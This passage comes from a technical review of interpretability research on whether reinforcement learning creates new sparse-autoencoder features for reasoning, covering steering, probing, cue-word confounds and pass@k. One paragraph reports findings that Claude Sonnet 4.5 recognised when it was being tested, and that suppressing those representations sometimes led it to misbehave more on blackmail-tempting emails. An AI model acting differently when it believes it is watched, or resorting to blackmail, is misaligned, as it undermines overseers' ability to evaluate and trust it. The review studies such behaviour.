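This is some of the best causal evidence for any group of features in this literature, but by design it covers only reinforced features. The first condition requires features to have been active already when the base model succeeded, so it excludes any that training created from nothing.

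Adding the features' directions to the base model at every token did not reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. Holding the features at a chosen level raised accuracy by at most 0.06, at a level of 0.75, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues infer that the features are part of a computation the model has to sustain as it writes, and that a fixed vector cannot replace this computation.

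The transplant may have failed for a simpler reason. A feature that fires during multiplication may depend on earlier layers having retrieved the right operands, and switching it on near the output does not supply the operands or the product. Training may therefore have improved the earlier layers, either by strengthening what was already there or by adding to it.

### More steps and a larger gain

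Du and colleagues attribute the main run's apparent plateau to their schedule, which gradually reduced the learning rate. They restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Format-blind accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and the share of answers in the wrapper from 0.108 to 0.983.

The starting figures look like those of the base model, because a model at the plateau should already have used the wrapper in about half of its answers, and this one used it in 11 per cent. The gain of 0.108 therefore probably covers the first phase of training as well as the extra steps. If the test again had 120 problems, which is consistent with the fractions, the gain is 13 more correct answers, or about 1.8 standard errors when the two scores are treated as independent. This is suggestive evidence of better reasoning, and Du and colleagues call the improvement modest.

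Du and colleagues also found that the gain depends on how much room a model has left to improve. Models already instruction-tuned for mathematics improved little on the format-blind measure, while the untuned mathematics model improved by 0.10 to 0.15. A long run on an untuned model is therefore a more promising place to look for new features than the short run that produced most of the feature results. Du and colleagues do not list which features changed during the 2,000 extra steps.

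In the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the same kinds of formatting features grew most. The ablations in those models were inconclusive, so the causal results apply only to the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Learning Tic-Tac-Toe

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) studies Tic-Tac-Toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions and a known best move for each. This makes it easier than in mathematics to list in advance everything a model might need to represent. Nagar and Tan trained three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and saved a checkpoint every 300 steps up to step 2,240.

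GRPO greatly improved play. The larger Qwen model initially chose a best move in 8.0 per cent of positions, even when the researchers forced it to use the required answer format. After training on legal moves and then on best moves, it did so in 75.6 per cent. It performed almost as well on held-out positions as on training positions, so it had not simply memorised the training set. The untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 complete games by making an illegal or unreadable move, while the trained model forfeited none of 154.

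Nagar and Tan then tested how well the activations separated positions by several properties. Some can be read directly from the prompt, such as whose turn it is and how far the game has advanced. Others require analysis, such as whether the player must block or can force a win. Nagar and Tan trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to see whether the information was present at all. A probe's score, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

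| Property | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Same position after rotation or reflection | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The base model already represented the turn and the stage perfectly, so training could not have added that information. The strategic score could have risen substantially but did not. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changes which features dominate the activations, without adding or removing concepts.

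Their evidence for the change in prominence is mixed. They encoded the activations with SAEs, mapped the results in two dimensions using t-SNE, and measured how cleanly each property separated positions along the map's main axis. At layer 12, separation by stage of the game grew 8.5-fold, while separation by turn fell to a seventeenth of its starting value. However, t-SNE keeps similar points together but can distort larger distances. When they instead used the largest direction of variation in the raw activations, the share explained by turn again fell, from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share explained by stage stayed near 0.20. The claim that training made the stage more prominent in absolute terms therefore depends on the map.

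It is also unclear whether the model uses the reorganised features to choose its moves. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one piece and had different best moves. They copied activations from the first position in each pair into the model's processing of the second. At layer 25, this made the model play the first position's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Shifting middle-layer activations along a direction that represents whose turn it is also left the moves unchanged. So the model did not choose its move in the layers that had changed most visibly.

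This leaves the main improvement unexplained. A model whose share of best moves rises from 8 to 76 per cent must work out more about the position somewhere. It could do so in late layers or in the reasoning it writes before answering. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their probes, placed at the end of the prompt, would miss anything worked out in that reasoning. They trained their SAEs on general web text, partly to avoid imposing the game's structure on the dictionary, but this also makes the dictionary unlikely to contain a direction specific to Tic-Tac-Toe. Their study provides good evidence against new strategic representations at the places they examined, but little evidence about new features elsewhere.

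### Old directions with new effects

Training can also keep a direction but change its effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found this in backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Both models read the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. Ward and colleagues took the layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking point, and subtracted the average over all comparable points:

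$$v = \mathrm{mean}(a_{\text{before backtracking}}) - \mathrm{mean}(a_{\text{all}})$$

Vectors computed separately for the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so both models represented something similar at the points in the text where the vectors were computed. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write words such as "wait" much more often, about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector did not directly promote "wait" as the next token, which suggests that it represents something more abstract that the reasoning model had learned to use.

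A study that tracked only when this direction was active could find an old feature that had changed little, and miss that its effect on behaviour was new. The result also makes it harder to test whether a feature was dormant by steering, because the direction may be present in the base model even if steering fails there. There may just be nothing downstream that responds to it.

Ward and colleagues studied one model, which was trained with supervised learning, so their result shows only that such reuse can happen. The direction was active throughout the text, even where no backtracking followed, and adding random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

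*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning reuse features of their base models. For each trained model, it uses a very small SAE to sort sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, then trains one steering vector per kind for the base model. As a solution is generated, both models predict each next token. Where they disagree, the SAE classifies the trained model's activations by kind of reasoning, and the corresponding vector is used to steer the base model.

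The table shows accuracy for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, in per cent.

| Base model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: steered | GSM8K: trained | MATH-500: base | MATH-500: steered | MATH-500: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
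| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |

Over these two sets and a third, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and trained models, though it was applied to only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. Steering in random directions made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent. For models that had learned from another model's solutions, the average recovery was only 11 per cent. This difference agrees with the contrast Shi and colleagues found between reinforcement and supervised learning. *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, similarly describes GRPO as amplifying existing capabilities and supervised training as replacing them.

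The researchers infer that the base model can already carry out the steps and that it learns when to use them during reinforcement learning. This inference is weaker because the experiment uses the trained model's activations to decide where and how to steer. Whatever allows the trained model to recognise the right moment could itself be a new feature, and the experiment doesn't show that the base model has it. Steering also recovers less of the gap on harder problems and in larger models. On MATH-500, it left half of the gap unclosed for the 7-billion-parameter model and two fifths for the largest.

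*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that reasoning training reorganises the model's internal dynamics as a whole. It treats a solution as a sequence of internal states and finds that fine-tuned reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, move between more clearly differentiated states than their base models do. This need not conflict with the finding that few features change, because a model could use almost the same features in a different order and for different lengths of time. Such a change would hardly show in a plot of average activity.

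Evidence from large commercial models is scarce, but one example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger over training. These representations were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model said much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

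An auditor would want to find this kind of change, and the intervention suggests that the features affect behaviour. However, the features' growth alone does not show whether they started near zero. Attributing that growth to reinforcement learning would also require separating the effects of that stage from those of the rest of the model's training.

### What repeated attempts can settle

An older, related debate concerns behaviour rather than features. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, without extending the range of problems it can solve. *ProRL* (2025) responds that training can extend that range with enough time. Du and colleagues cite further work on both sides, including a finding that even spurious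 rewards can raise accuracy.

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If researchers make *n* attempts and *c* are correct, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Training can make a model more reliable on a narrower range of problems, which raises its score with one attempt per problem but lowers it with many. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, the model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 8 to 60. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all of the 80, while the trained model still solves 60.

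Du and colleagues applied the measure to their 29 problems, which came from GSM8K and which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had got right only after reinforcement learning. These are the base model's results:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 solved | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

This supports Yue and co-authors for this model and problem set, but the test was not demanding. On average, the base model solved a problem in nearly one attempt out of four, so most problems were well within its reach. The test used only 29 problems, so up to about 10 per cent of all such problems could still be beyond the base model. The value at 32 attempts is also consistent with the base model having solved two of the problems only once in 64 tries, and a single correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. The gains that *ProRL* claims would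 have to appear on problems that a base model still fails to solve after far more attempts.

Even a decisive pass@k result would not settle whether training created features. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model would succeed in 36 per cent of attempts. Pass@64 would rise from almost zero to almost one, and researchers would report a new ability. Yet every step could depend on a feature that the base model already had but used less reliably.

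Conversely, a model can acquire a new feature with little change in pass@64. A base model might solve an equation in 5 per cent of attempts by trying numbers at random. Training might then give it a feature for factorising that raises its success rate to 90 per cent. The base model's pass@64 would already be 96 per cent, so the measure would show almost no new ability, even though the model had learned a better method.

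Feature counts don't settle the dispute about ability either. A dictionary can gain a feature for a closing phrase while the model solves the same problems as before. The backtracking direction suggests that training can also make new solutions possible by connecting existing features, without adding new ones.

Researchers can connect the two questions by checking whether a feature fires in the base model's rare correct solutions, as Du and colleagues did for their arithmetic set. The sample-difficulty study does not report this check for its 13 emerging features.

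## Testing whether a new feature stands for a reasoning step

When a feature is near zero in the base model and clearly active after reinforcement learning, and the rise is larger than chance would explain, researchers still have to find out what it responds to. A feature that fires where a solution goes back over an earlier step may represent checking, or it may detect only words like "wait" or "let me check", which tend to appear in the same solutions. These words are examples of cues, which are words, phrases or layouts that accompany a kind of reasoning.

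A feature's curve cannot separate the two explanations, because GRPO credits every token in a correct solution equally.

### Why sparse coding favours cues

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a simplified model to explain why an SAE may pick out the cue and lose the rest. They write the activation vector on a reasoning passage as

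$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here *v*<sub>1</sub> is the direction of the cue, which is the same in every passage. The vector *g* stands for everything that differs between passages, such as the phrasing and how a solution divides the problem. It spreads evenly over *n* other directions and has a typical length of 1. The numbers *a* and *b* set the strength of each part.

As with crosscoders, a sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. With *a* = *b* = 1, *n* = 100 and λ = 0.5, the cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.75. Each of the other 100 coordinates has a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25, so nearly all of them become zero. By the exact expression in the proof, the SAE keeps 56 per cent of the cue's squared length and 0.24 per cent of the rest, although the two parts started out equal in squared length.

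When activations vary along 1,000 directions and a TopK SAE allows 32 active features per input, one feature represents the cue and the other 31 capture only about a fifth of the remaining squared length.

The argument assumes that different passages of reasoning have no direction in common except the cue. If a language model had a single direction for checking a step, an SAE could represent it as easily as the word "wait". The theory explains how an SAE could capture only the cue if reasoning is spread over many directions, but it does not show that reasoning is spread out this way. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

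### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Those experiments start from features that other researchers might plausibly have called reasoning features. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from written-out reasoning and 1,000 from general web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, then compared the two sets using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

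$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{other}}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest *d*. The average *d* of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments. These differences are medium to large by the usual conventions, but the groups still overlap a lot. When the researchers ranked features by a related measure in one model, the top 100 had an average *d* of 0.83 and were more active on the reasoning passage in about 67 per cent of random pairs.

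They then found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and put a few of them into the web text. In the simplest version, they put three tokens into a 64-token passage, either at the start, scattered through it, or in place of other words. Other versions inserted two- or three-word sequences or included some of the words that usually came before the token. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its largest response to any version.

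The table shows the share of candidates that responded, in per cent. Ranges cover different layers and the two reasoning datasets.

| Model | Any clear response (*d* of at least 0.2) | Strong response (*d* of at least 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83 | 23–54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90 | 39–66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 59–77 | 25–46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83 | 26–37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46 | 6–8 |
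| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56 | 1–2 |

The headline range of 45 to 90 per cent covers the first three models and includes weak responses. A *d* of 0.2 means the inserted words moved a feature's average activation by a fifth of a standard deviation, which explains little of the feature's behaviour. The column for strong responses gives better evidence that a feature detects cues. Its values vary greatly between models, and few features in the Gemma 2 models responded strongly.

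The size of the response also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting cue words raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on real reasoning. The typical feature therefore responded partly to the cue words and partly to something else in real reasoning.

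If a feature fires strongly when "Wait" is inserted into a web page, it may be detecting the word itself. It may also represent an upcoming change of mind, which the word may lead the model to predict. Removing the word from real reasoning helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### Counterexamples from a second language model

Ma and colleagues tested this on candidates that had not responded to inserted words, taking up to 20 from each combination. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, a feature's strongest tokens and passages and asked it to guess what the feature detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

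- Text without reasoning that fitted the guess. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of the passages that had activated the feature most, with the same meaning and different wording. These counted if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round. The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

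None of the 248 features counted as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. The result was the same for another 117 features from Llama 3.1 and the Gemma 2 models. Many features activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

Feature 13118 in Gemma 3 4B fired on a solution that split 63 × 400 into two easier multiplications. It also fired on descriptions of separately wrapping china plates and pressing shirt collars. It did not fire on a paraphrase that described using patterns to simplify large multiplications. The researchers conclude that the feature detects language about handling parts one at a time.

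The result depends on what counts as reasoning. Someone who works out how to pack china safely is making a plan, so a feature for dividing a task into parts should activate on that text. Some of the paraphrases may also have removed the reasoning along with the wording. The original multiplication passage works through an example, but its paraphrase only mentions that such tricks exist. In another case, the original is a first-person plan for solving a subtraction problem, while the paraphrase only describes the method. A feature for planning the next step could correctly be inactive on that paraphrase.

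The standard is also severe, because a candidate fails if a capable model finds three exceptions of each kind in up to 50 attempts, however well the feature does on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues do not describe a positive control, such as a feature built to track reasoning, to show whether any feature could pass. Measuring how often a feature fires on a fixed set of paraphrases would be more informative than knowing that exceptions exist.

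The experiments still show that contrasting reasoning text with ordinary text gives weak grounds for naming a feature, but they do not rule out SAE features related to reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning, or that the reasoning may be spread over many features. They also did not test any of the 13 features that reportedly emerged during reinforcement learning.

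### Finished answers mistaken for good reasoning

The form of a whole answer can also act as a cue. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, because a checker usually rewards only answers it can find and read. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to use rewards to find reasoning features and found that the form of an answer can easily mislead such an analysis.

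The researchers took solutions from a public collection of GRPO outputs with rewards between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these solutions.

To measure how well the features separated the two groups, they used the silhouette score. For each solution, this compares the average distance *p* to solutions in its own group with the average distance *q* to those in the other group:

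$$s = \frac{q - p}{\max(p, q)}$$

A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The score was 0.005 when the researchers used every feature. They then kept only the features that each separated the groups on their own, mapped the solutions in two dimensions, and got a score of 0.79.

Most of that rise comes from the selection. With 16,384 features and 2,000 solutions, some features will separate the groups partly by chance, and the researchers measured the separation on the same solutions they had used to choose the features. They ran the same analysis with a public SAE trained on ordinary text, without the rewards. It scored 0.012 with all features. No feature met the selection threshold, and the 50 features that differed most between the groups scored only 0.02 after mapping. Nagilla and colleagues therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting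 their particular set of solutions.

The SAE's short training adds to this concern. Training ran for 500 steps with a batch size of 16. If each item in a batch was one activation vector, the SAE was trained on 8,000 vectors, about half its number of features.

The researchers also looked for simpler differences between the good and bad solutions. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A boxed answer appeared in 99 per cent of good solutions and 69 per cent of bad ones, while 100 per cent of good solutions and 83 per cent of bad ones closed the section reserved for reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers on such cues and measured the AUC of each classifier.

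| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All words and short phrases | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| The same, without digits or words related to answer format | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

The three structural cues give an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing, without any information about the argument. The boxed answer alone would give about 0.65. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects completeness, meaning whether the model produced a full, well-formed answer.

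That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the figures support. The uncertainty of ±0.20 is wide enough to include chance performance. Words also predict the label about equally well after the formatting terms are removed, so the groups differ in more than their endings. They could differ in reasoning quality, problem subject or writing style. The evidence more clearly supports the narrower claim that a feature that distinguishes rewarded solutions from unrewarded ones may be detecting a finished answer.

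The same confound could affect a feature's curve if researchers measure it on the models' own solutions. If the share of solutions with a boxed answer rises from 69 to 99 per cent during training, a feature that fires once per box will fire 43 per cent more often and follow the reward closely. Comparing only finished solutions of similar length would remove much of this effect.

### What steering can show

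Researchers who regard such features as part of the model's reasoning cite steering experiments as evidence. Galichin and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B with each of the 46 features identified by ReasonScore and manual checks, adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, 9 features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points.

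They tested the nine best features, and one that shortened solutions, on two further sets, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without steering, the model solved 16 of the 30 AIME problems by a majority vote over four answers, and scored 93.2 per cent on MATH-500 and 50.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The table shows how steering with each of the seven features for which they published figures changed these results. It gives accuracy changes as numbers of problems for AIME and percentage points for the other sets, and length changes in per cent.

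| Feature | AIME 2024: problems solved | AIME 2024: length | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: length | GPQA Diamond: accuracy | GPQA Diamond: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +1 | −10 | −0.2 | −13 | −3.5 | −15 |
| 4395 | +1 | +19 | +2.2 | +5 | +2.0 | +8 |
| 16441 | +2 | +13 | +1.8 | +5 | +4.0 | +5 |
| 16778 | +1 | +14 | +0.8 | +21 | +1.0 | +14 |
| 25953 | +2 | +3 | +1.0 | +8 | +3.0 | +3 |
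| 46691 | +1 | +13 | +1.0 | +8 | +4.0 | +1 |
| 61104 | +4 | −3 | +1.8 | −8 | +3.0 | −5 |

Five of the seven features lengthened solutions on all three sets, by up to 21 per cent, which is good evidence that the directions affect how long the model continues. The link with accuracy is weaker. With those five, the model solved only one or two more AIME problems, but feature 61104, which shortened solutions on every set, had the largest gain, four problems. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose most of these features because they did well on that set. The published table also includes no comparison with random directions of the same size.

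Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied particular behaviours in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They split solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into steps at the line breaks and trained a small SAE (2,048 features) on the activations at those breaks. They had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or neither. They then averaged the directions of the features that were active mainly on reflection to get a reflection vector *w* of length 1.

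While the model wrote new solutions, they changed how much of this vector was present at the end of each step:

$$h' = h + s\,w\,(w^{\top}h)$$

A strength *s* of −1 removes the component along *w*, and a strength of 1 doubles it. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps followed the strength closely:

| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

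The vectors also worked outside mathematics, although the SAE was trained only on solutions to mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, amplifying the backtracking vector raised the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3, and weakening it lowered the number to 6.5. The vector is therefore unlikely to represent a purely mathematical cue.

A feature that encodes only a general cue for reflection would still explain the results. If steering makes the model write "Wait" more often, the model will also re-examine its work more often, because it has learned from many solutions that a second look follows this word. Ma and colleagues describe how a feature that encodes only a cue word could both separate reasoning from other text and change the model's behaviour.

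This explanation is hard to avoid because Zhang and colleagues intervened on the output of the model's final layer, at the last token of each step. No later layer processes that vector, and the model uses it only to choose the next token. Any effect on the solution must therefore have come through the choice of the next step's first token. The results show that this choice controls how much the model reflects, but they can't show that the vector represents reflection in any richer sense.

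The same researchers found another vector by searching for directions that made the model's predictions more certain. Steering with it made "Wait" and "Alternatively" less common at the start of steps. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell only from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Most of the removed reflection may have contributed little to the answers, though 30 problems are too few to be sure.

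Galichin and colleagues steered at layer 19, where their directions could affect 13 later layers, so steering could have done more than change the next word. To test this, researchers could directly raise the probability of the cue words until they appeared as often as under steering. If solutions became equally long and accurate, the words would explain the effect. Researchers could also steer while preventing the model from writing those words. If the model still went back over its steps using different wording, the feature would probably not be a simple cue detector.

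Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top-ranked features. One left accuracy on AIME 2024 at 26.7 per cent, and the others lowered it to 20.0 and 10.0. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 and 13.6. The larger drops suggest that a steering strength of 2 damaged the model, and the researchers did not try a weaker one. They do not treat steering as a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

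*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly reflect the input from features that mainly affect the output. An input feature could track a reasoning step accurately and still do little when amplified, while an output feature could produce the step's usual wording without tracking the step. Researchers therefore need evidence about both what activates a feature and what the model can no longer do when the feature is removed.

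### Feature 17778: "we can write"

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* interprets feature 17778, one of its 13 emerging features, as constructing mathematical expressions because the feature fires on "we can write" before a new equation. In worked solutions, that phrase and the construction of an equation usually occur together, so the passages where the feature fires most strongly fit at least three explanations. The feature may detect the phrase, detect that an equation is about to appear, or represent the step of turning known facts into an equation.

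None of the following proposed checks has a published result for this feature. They are ordered by the resources they need, from least to most. The first three need only the trained model, its SAE and some written examples.

**Paraphrase.** Researchers can take a sentence such as "The length is twice the width *w* and the perimeter is 36, so we can write 2(*w* + 2*w*) = 36" and replace "so we can write" with "which gives", "hence" or a full stop. This removes the phrase but keeps the reasoning step. The feature may fire on a different word in the new version, so researchers should take its highest activation between the last fact and the equation.

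**Cue insertion** places the phrase "we can write" in a sentence unrelated to mathematics, such as "If the hotel loses our booking, we can write to the manager." A phrase detector should fire on this sentence, but a feature for constructing equations should not.

**Matched text without reasoning.** This test keeps the phrase and the equation but removes the step of constructing the equation: "The book prints 2(*w* + 2*w*) = 36. On the board we can write 2(*w* + 2*w*) = 36." The second sentence only copies the equation. This is the test that distinguishes a feature for the reasoning step from one that only anticipates an equation, because the latter would fire here as well as on the paraphrases.

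One test is to ablate the feature and compare the effect with that of ablating size-matched controls. The experimenter gives the model the facts and the words "so we can write", removes the feature's contribution on those words, and lets the model continue. Since the words are already there, any effect must come from what the feature represents and not from a change in wording. The controls are other features that fire on the same words and contribute vectors of similar length, removed one at a time. If the feature represents the step, removing it should produce more wrong equations than removing a control. Du and colleagues used matched controls in this way for their arithmetic features.

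Researchers should count missing equations separately from wrong ones, because a feature that only detects a phrase might still help the model predict that an equation comes next. They also need about 700 examples in each condition to detect a rise in wrong equations from 10 to 15 per cent, if the two sets are independent. A null result would be only weak evidence that the feature doesn't stand for the step, since other features may carry the same information.

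**A second SAE.** A further check is to train another SAE on the same activations with a different seed, find the feature whose firing pattern is closest to that of 17778, and repeat the first three checks on it. An ordinary TopK SAE would be useful here because the original was a Temporal SAE, which favours features that stay active over several tokens. If no feature in the second SAE behaves similarly, the boundaries of 17778 may result from how the first SAE was trained, and neither label would be well supported.

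| Proposed check | If it detects the phrase | If it anticipates an equation | If it represents the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Goes silent | Still fires | Still fires |
| Cue insertion | Fires | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Matched text without reasoning | Fires | Fires | Stays silent or fires weakly |
| Ablation with the phrase supplied | No more wrong equations than with controls | More missing equations, but no more wrong ones | More wrong equations than with controls |
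| Second SAE | Closest match also follows the phrase | Closest match also follows the layout | Closest match also follows the step |

The results may well be mixed. Suppose the feature fires on 90 of 100 original sentences, 50 of 100 paraphrases and 40 of 100 insertions. It would respond to both the phrase and the step, and the method of Ma and colleagues would probably reject it as a confound. Reporting all three rates would describe the feature better than calling it either a reasoning feature or a confound.

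Researchers could also run the first three checks at several checkpoints, using the same sentences each time, to find out what emerged during training. If the feature doesn't fire on any sentence at step 2 and fires only on those with "we can write" at step 58, training made the model respond more strongly to a phrase. If it fires on the phrase early and on the paraphrases only later, an existing phrase detector has broadened into something closer to a reasoning feature. A plot of the feature's overall activity could look the same in both cases.
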